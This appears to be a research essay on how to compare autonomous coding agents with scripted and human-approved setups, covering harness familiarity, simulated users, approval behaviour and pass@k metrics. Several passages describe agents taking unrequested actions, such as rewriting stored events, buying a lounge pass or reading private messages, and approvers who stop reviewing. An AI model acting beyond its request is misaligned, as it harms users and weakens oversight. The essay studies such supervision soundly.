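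Developers now train across several harnesses to prevent such overfitting. The KAT-Coder team uses mini-swe-agent, whose simple loop gives a clean training signal, alongside products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, which are closer to what customers run. Xiaomi's team considers such products a poor fit for reinforcement learning because they contain many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, which the model may learn to ignore, and because their parts are hard to vary one at a time. The team instead builds several small harnesses from one minimal agent loop. During training, the model's average score on a set of long coding tasks rose from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses that it had not trained in.

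Training a model in a variety of harnesses doesn't always help. In *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses did slightly better on software tasks than one trained in a single harness, but worse on database tasks and in simulated apps. The harnesses named in the two company reports are all agent loops, so training across them should make a model a more adaptable agent, but it doesn't prepare it to be one step in a script.

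### Testing familiar and unfamiliar harnesses

The easiest check is to keep the released weights and run the agent in both a harness from its training and one it has never seen, to test how much of its lead depends on practice with a particular interface. If the calendar agent leads the script by 15 bugs in the familiar harness and by 3 in the unfamiliar one, much of the lead may come from that practice, although the unfamiliar harness could also be worse.

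Yu and colleagues separated these two explanations by training two copies of their model on the same tasks with the same recipe. They trained one copy only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table gives the average share of tasks solved per attempt on ClawEval, a set of everyday tool-use tasks, with the gain over the original model in brackets.

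| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% (+13.5) | 14.7% (+3.3) | 16.8% (+4.6) |
| All three harnesses | 48.5% (+16.0) | 20.9% (+9.5) | 32.5% (+20.3) |

Training in ZeroClaw improved scores there about three to four times as much as in the two unseen harnesses. The gap between ZeroClaw and Codex was 29 points with the first trained copy and 16 points with the second, though neither harness had changed. All three harnesses run agents, so the experiment shows how training changes the gap between arms but doesn't measure the gap between an agent and a script. The second copy may have had a little more variety in its training than the table suggests, since its scores are identical to those of the paper's main model, which also trained in a plain ReAct loop.

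Polar, another system for training models inside unmodified harnesses, produced an even wider spread. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its gains for one model ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own harness, to 22.6 points in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code was probably small because the model already knew that harness. If so, much of the gain in Codex came from learning to use Codex rather than from getting better at programming.

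But familiarity with a harness isn't the only factor in how well a model performs. Li and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and found that models often didn't do best in their own vendor's harness. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, a set of hard command-line tasks, it solved 57% in OpenHands and 49% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra didn't get its highest score in Codex on any of the three. DeepSeek V4 Pro got its highest score on the command-line tasks in DeepSeek's harness, but its lowest scores on the other two benchmarks there.

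These results come from one counted run per task, and the vendor's product is only a guess at the harness a model trained in. The main practical problem with this check is that an outsider usually can't tell whether a harness is unfamiliar to a closed model, though the two company reports name some of their training harnesses. A tester could change the tool names and the layout of the history, as Kim and colleagues did with the tools, and see how much of the agent's lead remains.

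### Testing several stages of one model

An experimenter can also run every arm on several versions of a model from different points in its training, to see whether the gap between arms widens or narrows as the model gets more agent training. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, one of the few direct comparisons of an agent with a single call.

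The task uses Django, a framework for building websites. The model writes a missing method (a named block of code) from a description, and Django's own tests check the result. In the single call, the model receives the whole source file without that method. As an agent in SWE-agent, it receives only the file's path and has to open the file itself. SWE-agent-LM is the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size, further trained on recorded agent runs.

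| Model | Single call | Agent, 10 steps | Agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.92% | 0.0% | Not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.85% | 24.51% | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.07% | 8.59% | Not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.57% | 39.62% | 63.51% |

The result reversed for the smaller model. The single call led by 53 points before agent training, and the agent led by 19 afterwards. Most of that reversal happened because the single call's score fell sharply. On 113 of the 359 methods, the model was right before agent training but afterwards wrapped its code in tags, so the grader couldn't run it. This is another case of format overfitting, and a more lenient grader might have accepted some of those answers.

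The larger model kept its single-call ability and still scored higher with a single call than as an agent, by 27 points when the agent had ten steps and by 3 points when it had 75. Ten steps were evidently too few. The task also suits a single call, since the prompt already contains the relevant file, while the agent has to use steps to open it. On the calendar bug, where nobody knows which file is at fault, the agent could easily score higher.

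Agent training can lower a model's score in the bounded configuration, even on closely related work. In another of Shibaev and colleagues' tests, the model gets a Django file with one broken method and the resulting error report, and has to fix the method in a single call. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fixed 47.4% of the methods. Two versions of it trained on agent runs, SWE-agent-LM-32B and OpenHands LM 32B, fixed 40.1% and 13.9%. As agents on SWE-bench Verified, these two versions scored 40.2% and 37.2%, up from 7.0% for the original model. In a comparison that used only the trained weights, the measured benefit of autonomy would include both the agent's improvement and the single call's decline.

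Training also changes how much a model's scores differ between agent harnesses. Xiaomi's team tested a 9-billion-parameter model at three stages of training in seven harnesses, four of which the team used for the reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score across harnesses, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% (36.4–60.6) | 27.5% (15.2–33.5) |
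| After imitating data from the larger MiMo models | 62.3% (58.5–65.3) | 44.4% (40.3–46.6) |
| After reinforcement learning in four harnesses | 65.7% (61.1–67.9) | 46.5% (42.6–48.5) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 24 points to 7 after the imitation stage and stayed there after reinforcement learning. This last stage still helped more in the harnesses it had used, raising scores on the company's own coding test by an average of 7.4 points in the four training harnesses and 3.9 in the other three.

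*Harness-S* shows that training can give a model almost all the benefit of better harnesses. Zhang and colleagues had software write many variants of one original harness, each meant to fix particular failures. During training, the model first attempts each task in the original harness. If every attempt fails, it tries again in several variants and learns from those runs instead. Another program picks the most promising variant for each task.

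Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 43% of tasks in simulated apps at least once in three attempts with the original harness, and 57% with the chosen variants. After training, it solved 68% with either. The variants' advantage in average success rate per attempt fell from 13.5 points to 4.6. The ranking of harnesses also changed during training in the same project, as variants that had beaten the original harness sometimes fell behind it.

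Comparing training stages doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with agent work, because models at later stages have usually also learned more about programming. Models at the earliest stages may be unable to run as agents at all. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved nothing in ten steps, and we can infer little from this about what autonomy adds for a model that can use tools.

### Training a separate copy for each arm

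The third approach starts with one pretrained model, makes a copy for each arm, and post-trains each copy inside its own arm using the same amount of computation. The arms no longer have the same weights, but unlike the other two approaches, this experiment can show which arrangement works better when the model has been trained for it.

Let S(h, g) be the score in arm h of a copy trained in arm g. Testing a released, agent-trained model measures

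S(agent, agent) − S(script, agent),

whereas testing separately trained copies measures

S(agent, agent) − S(script, script).

The first result exceeds the second by S(script, script) − S(script, agent), which is the drop in the script's score when it runs on weights trained for the agent instead of weights trained for the script.

The single call's loss from using agent-trained weights can be larger than the agent's lead. Shibaev and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B directly to write missing methods in a single call, and it scored 58.2%, 34 points above the ten-step agent's 24.5%. With the agent-trained weights, the single call scored 19 points below the agent, a loss of 52 points compared with the weights trained for single calls. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the loss is only about 4 points, since the copy trained for single calls scored 71.0% and the agent-trained one 66.6%.

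These figures only illustrate the formula. The copies had different training data and different amounts of training, and the small agent had only ten steps. Shibaev and colleagues also trained their own copies on the same kind of task they tested them on, whereas SWE-agent-LM was trained to fix issues.

Kim and colleagues ran a better-controlled version with agent harnesses. They trained some copies of a model in a sparse harness and added more informative descriptions and hints only for the test, while other copies also had that information during training. With the 7-billion-parameter model and one of the two training algorithms, the copies trained with the information scored 20.7 or 22.5 points higher, depending on how much information they had. Extra training with 20% of the original budget raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score in the most informative harness from 67.6% to 75.9%,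 still 6.2 points below a copy trained there from the start.

The models are small and old, and the most helpful hints came from inside the simulator, so a real harness might not be able to supply them. Still, the result suggests that if an experimenter improves a script by adding tools or hints the model never trained with, the score may greatly understate what that script could do.

Some skills carry over from bounded training to agent work. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained for the separate steps of an Agentless-style workflow, including writing tests. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified in that workflow. After further training on about 5,000 recorded agent runs, it solved 48.6% as an agent in one attempt. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the workflow chose among many candidate patches. But the agent result suggests that finding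 and fixing faults takes partly the same skill in both configurations.

"Equal computation" needs to be defined as carefully for training as for testing. Because agent runs use far more computation than single calls, a copy trained on single calls would get many more attempts from the same budget. It seems best to measure computation in dollars here too, and to report how many tasks and attempts each copy had. Both copies should learn from the same final grader, and the experimenter should then run each copy in both arms to measure all four values of S.

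Such an experiment is expensive but no longer requires a large laboratory. Yu and colleagues trained on eight chips, and Xiaomi has released its 9-billion-parameter model along with the training tasks, small harnesses and training software. A research group could train one copy of that model in an agent loop and another in a scripted repair loop.

### The deployer's case for using released weights

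A company that uses a closed model through its vendor's service can't replace the model's post-training. If GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 fixes more of the calendar program's bugs as an agent, the manager gets those extra fixes whether they come from autonomy or from agent training. Correcting the score for that training would give her a figure for a model she can't buy. The comparison on released weights is therefore the right one for her decision, and training separate copies would waste money.

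The next release won't necessarily improve her position, either. If developers keep training models mainly as agents, agents will keep this advantage, and bounded systems will keep running on models trained for something else. The manager should still test the harness she intends to use, because Li and colleagues often found that a model did better outside its vendor's product.

The argument is weaker for a team that uses downloadable weights. Shibaev and colleagues trained their single-call copies on 3,180 examples, which many software companies could collect from their own code. Such a team could realistically adapt a model to its script, and should include that model in the comparison before concluding that it needs an agent.

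The argument also doesn't cover people deciding what developers should build. Shah and colleagues want to know how much capability would be lost by bounding autonomy, and Mitchell and colleagues argue against building fully autonomous agents. If an agent-trained model fixes 15 fewer bugs in a script than as an agent, part of that loss may come from how the developer spent its training budget. Training the model for the script might let it fix most of those bugs, or very few if the script never gives it the faulty file. Testing the released weights on more bugs can't distinguish between these two cases.

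## Who plays the human in an approval-gated configuration?

An approval-gated configuration needs someone to approve the model's actions, so its score depends on both the model and that person. If the calendar team's autonomous agent fixes 60 bugs and its gated agent fixes 55, a strict approver may have blocked five useful repairs. A more lenient approver might have let them through, and an expert might have raised the total to 70.

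Having real people approve every action is slow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant. Those who judged all 18 of its actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, approving 30 commands for each of 100 bugs would take more than six hours, and repository commands are usually harder to judge than actions like booking a taxi.

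Results can also differ between groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people played customers of an online shop whose agent ran on GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English.

Many experimenters use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human. It is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue, but its knowledge, ability and instructions become part of the experimental arm.

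### Refusing, clarifying and advising

The human in this arm can do three different jobs. On the calendar bug, she acts as an approver if she refuses a command that would delete old events, as a clarifier if she explains what the vague report meant, and as an adviser if she uses her expert knowledge to point out that the fault is in the date library.

Approvers' jobs differ in how much information reaches the model. If the approver can only refuse, the model learns only that this action may not run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several kinds of approval prompt. Some accept only "allow" or "deny", some also take written feedback, and some let the user edit an action before it runs. An approver who can edit actions can do part of the task herself, so an experimenter should report which options the approver had.

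A success score may not reflect an approver's value. If every action in a test is harmless, the approver can't raise the score and will lower it by refusing something useful. Yan avoided this problem by including 7 actions that went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, alongside 11 that the task required. Participants who judged every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the others, whereas automatic approval would have let through all of both.

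Even a 6% refusal rate for useful actions adds up over a long run. If refusals were independent, only about 16% of 30-command runs would have none, though the model can propose something else after a refusal.

People's refusals also depend heavily on the action. In the same group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. A stand-in that refuses actions at random would imitate these approvers poorly, even if its overall refusal rate matched theirs.

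### Building a stand-in

An experimenter who builds a simulated user has to choose its model, its instructions, which facts to give it but not the agent, and how much of the agent's work to show it.

The most tightly controlled stand-ins for the human use a model little or not at all. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents clarify vague instructions, uses fixed rules and a table of prepared answers. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) use a model only to match questions to answers. They remove several facts from each task and store them in a list. When the agent asks a question, Llama 3.3 70B checks whether the question targets one of those facts. If it does, the software returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Because this stand-in can't volunteer ideas, its reasoning ability adds little to the agent's score.

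A stand-in that writes its own replies is more lifelike but harder to confine. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets a shortened GitHub issue, and GPT-4o plays a user who has the full one. GPT-4o is told to answer only from the full issue and otherwise to say that it doesn't have the information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model as a supervisor, which checks that each draft reply is accurate and complete and doesn't go beyond the question. The agent sees only the approved version.

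An approver's decision also depends on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on files, so users can't make an informed choice. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. To isolate the effect of presentation, two of the interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists them by time and the other organises them by their combined consequences. A simulated approver may be much less sensitive to this change than a person, since a model can read a long log without getting bored.

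### What Magentic-UI's simulated users added

The best-known experiment of this kind is Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a system that lets a user edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve risky actions. They tested it on 162 GAIA tasks with GPT-4o as the agents' model, once without a user and once with each of two simulated users.

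Both simulated users were models without tools. They commented on the plan, helped when the agent asked, and supplied a final answer if the agent gave none. They didn't approve or refuse individual actions, so the experiment measures the effect of advice rather than approval.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
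| No user | 30.3% | | |
| Stronger model (o4-mini) as user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model as user, with a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback can greatly improve completion. But the help requests can't explain most of the improvement. The stronger user added about 20 completed tasks, but the agent asked it for help in only about 7. The user with the plans added about 35, and the agent asked it for help in about 16. The rest must have come from comments on the plan, final answers the simulated user wrote, or chance.

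The arm with the stronger user contains a second, better model. In a separate test, Magentic-UI running on o4-mini completed 42.5% of GAIA's test questions with no user at all. That test used different questions, so the match with the arm's 42.6% is only suggestive. Still, a team with access to o4-mini might have done just as well by giving it the whole task.

The other user ran on the same model as the agents but also had the human-written plans, which often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the user's prompt to stop it from revealing the answer, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks in which the agent produced a final answer. In a further 18% of tasks, about 29, the simulated user wrote the final answer itself. The answer could therefore have come from the plan in about 37 tasks, slightly more than the total gain of 35. The published results don't show how many of the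 37 were correct or how many the agent would have solved alone, so leakage may explain much of the gain or only a little.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users rarely have a worked solution to their own question, and they don't read everything. In a 12-person study, participants often edited the plan, usually to add a preference. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

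### Giving the autonomous arm the same facts

The simplest way to separate a person's knowledge from her involvement is to start by giving the autonomous arm everything she knows. Li and colleagues did this with 100 programming tasks based on real Upwork freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request. In the standard condition, it questions a simulated client with no time limit, then builds the software without further help. The table shows the share of tasks in which the software passed every acceptance test.

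| Model | No contact with the client | Questions the client first | All requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Contact with the client raises GPT-5.6 Luna's score 43 points over the first column but leaves it 26 points below the third. The gain mostly comes from learning the missing requirements, without which hardly anyone could build the right software. The remaining 26 points are what the agent loses by having to get those requirements through conversation. The third column is therefore the right control for a researcher who wants to know what interaction itself adds. A manager whose clients write vague requests can use that setup only if someone writes the full requirements, and the time that takes should count against it.

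GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the two coding models and also played the client in every run, so only Luna talked to a copy of itself. It gained more from the conversation than the other coding model did, but the experiment can't show whether talking to a copy of itself was the reason.

HiL-Bench is a much harsher test because its agents discover what is missing only after they have started work, and they fail unless they obtain every hidden fact. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 69.1% of tasks when it had all the facts at the start, and on 9.4% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models almost never solved without asking, so these drops show how badly the models judged when to ask. They don't measure how much human supervision lowers the success rate on ordinary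 tasks.

The agent's instructions explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify critical details before it starts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that their models mostly didn't ask anything without such an instruction, so they made interaction compulsory. A configuration with a well-informed human may therefore score no better than full autonomy because the prompt didn't tell the model to ask the human questions.

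*Ambig-SWE* also shows how the simulated human can give one arm extra information. Its simulated user can tell the agent which files need changing, but the arm with the full issue doesn't get that information. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of issues when it obtained the file locations and 37.9% when it didn't. These figures don't cleanly measure the effect of the locations, because the agent chose when to ask for them and obtained them for only 9% of issues. The interactive arm still scored below the full-issue arm for every model, so the extra information probably makes that gap look smaller than it should. Giving the locations to both arms, or to neither, would have removed the problem.

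### One bug under seven conditions

Suppose the report of the 29 February crash doesn't say that a yearly event on that date should appear on 28 February in non-leap years, but the hidden tests check for this. Suppose also that the agent tends to guess 1 March and plans to rewrite every stored event, though nobody asked it to.

| Condition | What would probably happen | What the condition helps to measure |
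|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy, original report | The agent guesses 1 March, fails the tests and rewrites the stored events | The starting point |
| Full autonomy, with the rule added to the report | It passes the tests but still rewrites the events | The value of the missing fact |
| A gate that approves everything | The same as in the first row, only later | The effect of the delay and of the gate's software |
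| A gate run by the same model, with no extra facts | The stand-in may refuse the rewrite, but it can only guess the date | The value of a second look |
| A gate run by the same model, which knows the rule | The agent passes if it asks, or if the stand-in objects to 1 March | How well the fact travels through the human role |
| A gate run by a stronger model | The stand-in may catch both mistakes, or dictate the patch | The value of a second model |
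| A gate run by the program's maintainer | She probably knows the rule, but she may approve the rewrite without reading it | Whether the simulated results hold for people |

If the team ran only the first and fifth conditions, it would credit approval for a repair that one extra sentence in the report could have produced. The second condition prevents this mistake. It also shows that an autonomous agent still rewrites the stored events even when it knows the rule.

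The gate that approves everything should score about the same as full autonomy. If it scores much lower, the team should check for a fault in the gate's software or a time limit that includes the wait for approval. This condition also resembles some real use. Of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

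A stand-in that runs on the same model and has no extra information adds model calls, so the autonomous agent should get the same budget to check its own work. If the agent then catches the needless rewrite just as often, the gain came from checking and didn't require a separate approver. For the stand-in that runs on a stronger model, the control is that stronger model working alone.

The stand-in's instructions must also specify whether it may volunteer information. If it only answers questions, the agent may never learn the rule. If it objects to every wrong guess, its repeated refusals may steer the agent to the correct patch, even when it may say only "yes" or "no".

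### How many failures before asking?

A human adviser can also be available all the time or only when the agent is stuck. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) represents this choice as a numerical limit, n_max. Its agent plays the video game Minecraft, where it has to gather materials and make tools. The agent counts its consecutive failures, n, and asks a human expert for help when n exceeds n_max. A higher limit makes the agent more independent, and an infinite limit makes it fully autonomous.

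Ten people with Minecraft experience each served as the expert on all 15 tasks. With a limit of three failures, the agent completed 82% of the hard tasks, compared with 10% when it worked alone. Wang and colleagues then varied the limit on two tasks. On the stone pickaxe task, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply above three. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent succeeded every time with limits of up to five. Testing the human-assisted arm at only one limit could therefore make it seem less reliable, or seem to need more expert time, than it would at a better limit.

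The 72-point gain on hard tasks is only partly due to the experts. A separately trained model with 32 billion parameters questioned each expert and turned the advice into a plan. When the experts saw the agent's log and gave advice without this model, the agent completed 68% of the hard tasks, and the experts needed about 310 seconds per task instead of 79.

Most of the remaining gain probably came from knowledge the agent lacked, such as that digging down is the best way to find stone. That hint fits in one sentence, though Wang and colleagues may be right that nobody could write down in advance all such advice for the whole game. A control arm with the experts' most common hints in its prompt would show how much of the benefit depended on getting advice at the right moment.

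### Simulated users against real ones

A stand-in may still behave differently from a person even when the facts and the model are matched. Two studies have tested whether it does on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings or shop orders according to a company's policy. Neither study has an arm without a user, so they test the simulated human but don't compare agents with bounded systems.

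*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. Four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour made it look worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism.

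The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, were too helpful. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. In one example, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. A person bluntly rejected it and repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested how to continue. A simulated approver with the same habits would probably refuse too rarely, though the study didn't test approval.

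Asking a model to behave more like a human does not reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its overall similarity to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, because some habits became more human while others went beyond human levels.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users don't simply inflate success rates. Changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate as an agent from 67.0% to 75.9% on the 115 shop tasks. They then selected 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five runs the agent had completed with a simulated user, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with the simulated user and 45.2% with people in the United States.

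The two averages are close because large errors cancel out. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time with a simulated user, its success rate with people was 39.0%. The average absolute gap across levels was 15.1 points. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck, because some tasks that fail five times would succeed on the sixth attempt. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent completed about 68% of all the shop tasks with the same simulated user, so repeated runs should move the rate up towards 68%. With only three tasks per level, though, one unusual task could have a large effect.

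These errors are more serious when comparing configurations than when comparing models. An easy simulated customer helps both models if both face it, but it can inflate only the gated configuration's score if the other configuration has no simulated user. An inflation of 14 points would be nearly as large as the calendar agent's 15-bug lead over its script.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. They also note that their results may not extend to coding. The calendar team could run all 100 bugs with a simulated approver and perhaps 15 with human maintainers, then check whether the gated and autonomous arms still rank the same way. More than one maintainer has to handle each bug in the smaller set so that the team can estimate how much the result depends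 on the approver.

### Evidence that approval is real

Having a person approve each action doesn't guarantee that the person reviews it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks classify an agent by how people actually supervise it. An agent counts as having human approval for every important action only if the logs show that approvers take time over decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes refuse them. If approvers accept everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, regardless of its settings. By the same rule, an experimenter whose approvers clicked "yes" within a second each time should not report the arm as approval-gated.

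The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review an agent's actions. Claude Code's users approved 97% of prompts, which could be careless or correct. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 30 are bad. An approver who refuses those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second will catch only about one bad command.

Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal, which the software stops before it takes effect, and measuring how often the approver catches it. An experimenter also needs to know how often the approver refuses good proposals. Yan's participants refused about 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the required ones, a difference of 54 percentage points. An approver who refused at random would have an expected difference of zero, however often she refused.

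Looking only at refusals can also miss some supervision. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, developers who watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary look less closely at approval requests. The logs should therefore record interruptions too. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agent actions, so most would have had little evidence of their supervision.

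Approvers may also become less careful with practice. Yan's sessions had only 18 actions and took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, which is too short to show what happens after hundreds of prompts. Hsu and colleagues cite long-running automation research finding that people who monitor a competent system become slow and disengaged. An experiment with real approvers should therefore plant errors both early and late in a long session. If an approver catches most errors in the first hour and almost none in the fourth, the experimenter should report the two periods separately, because the later runs were close to fully autonomous.

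## Should configurations be ranked by one success or by repeated success?

An agent that fixes the calendar bug on Monday may fail on it on Tuesday, even with the same approver, because the model's responses are sampled randomly. If the calendar team's agent fixes 60 of 100 bugs, it may always fix the same 60 and never the other 40, or it may have a 60% chance of fixing each bug. The team could safely let the first kind of agent work unsupervised on its 60 bugs, but the second kind would gain far more from retrying.

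### Three ways to count successes

Let p be the probability that a configuration solves a particular task in one run. Each of these scores is a mean over all the tasks:

- **average success**, the mean of p, is the share of tasks the configuration should solve in one run (many papers call it pass@1)
- **pass@k**, the mean of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds
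- **pass^k**, the mean of pᵏ, is the probability that all k runs succeed

An experimenter doesn't know p, but she can run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of p is c/n. To estimate the other two scores for a task, she considers every way of picking k of the n recorded runs:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k)

"n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. The fraction in the first formula is the share of picks that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. Suppose six of ten runs fix the calendar bug and k is 4. There are 210 ways to pick four runs. One pick contains only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 1/210, or 99.5%. Fifteen picks contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/210, or 7.1%.

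Substituting 0.6 for p gives 97.4% for pass@k and 13.0% for pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k for a similar reason. The counting formulas are right on average, but they need at least k runs of every task.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where tests can check every sample. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of Python problems, credits the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and the counting formula to the 2021 paper. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* to measure how consistently an agent behaves in customer service, where it may face the same request many times. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of their tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

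### How a ranking flips

Suppose configuration A always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 20% of the time, while configuration B solves each task 65% of the time.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 65% |
| pass@2 | 68% | 88% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 98% |
| pass^2 | 52% | 42% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 18% |

B leads on average success and on pass@k, but A leads on pass^k. The reason is that A's success rates vary from task to task and B's don't. For k = 2, the effect has an exact formula. If m is the average success and v is the variance of p across tasks, then

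pass^2 = m² + v

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v.

Spread therefore raises pass^2 by exactly as much as it lowers pass@2. A has a v of 0.16, which raises its pass^2 from 36% to 52% and lowers its pass@2 from 84% to 68%. B has no spread. The formulas are longer for larger k, but at a given average, more unequal success rates still tend to raise pass^k and lower pass@k.

Success rates vary a lot from task to task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the model DeepSWE-preview, in the harness r2e-gym, had an average success rate of 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. Readers therefore can't work out pass@5 or pass^5 from the average alone.

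A script might well resemble A, since it handles the kinds of bug its authors foresaw and few others, while an agent can take a different route each time. But this is a guess, and an agent that checks its own work might be more consistent than the script.

### The same reversal among real models

The clearest examples of such reversals compare models, not configurations. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called Thinkingbox and ran 18 models in it, 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. A task might be to change a hotel booking or give an employee access to an application, and the agent passes only if the company's database ends up exactly right. All the models had the same prompts, tools and simulated user.

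| Model | Average success | Solved at least once (pass@20) | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 tasks (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 tasks (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 tasks (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 tasks (13.4%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in the same way as A and B. Their average success rates are less than a point apart, but Astra either always or never solved 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on 99. Kimi-K3 therefore has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models. Astra ranks fifth on average success, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20. Its rank on average success is uncertain because several models are close together, but Astra reliably solved 231 tasks and Kimi-K3 68, a difference far too large to be noise.

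Li and colleagues report Kimi-K3's pass^20 as 17.60% because they used the shortcut; the counting formula gives 13.4%. The shortcut counts a task solved in 19 of 20 runs as 36% of a success. They chose it because the counting formula gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The shortcut is reasonable for a chart, but readers need to know which formula each paper used before comparing pass^k values. The 47.53% reported for Claude Opus 5 matches the counting formula, so the published column seems to mix the two.

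Pass^k is also sensitive to faults that have nothing to do with the model. Li and colleagues count service errors as failures. If 1% of runs failed that way, a system that never made a mistake of its own would score only 82% on pass^20. An agent that makes 30 calls per run is more likely to hit a service error than a system that makes one, so an experimenter should report technical failures separately for each arm.

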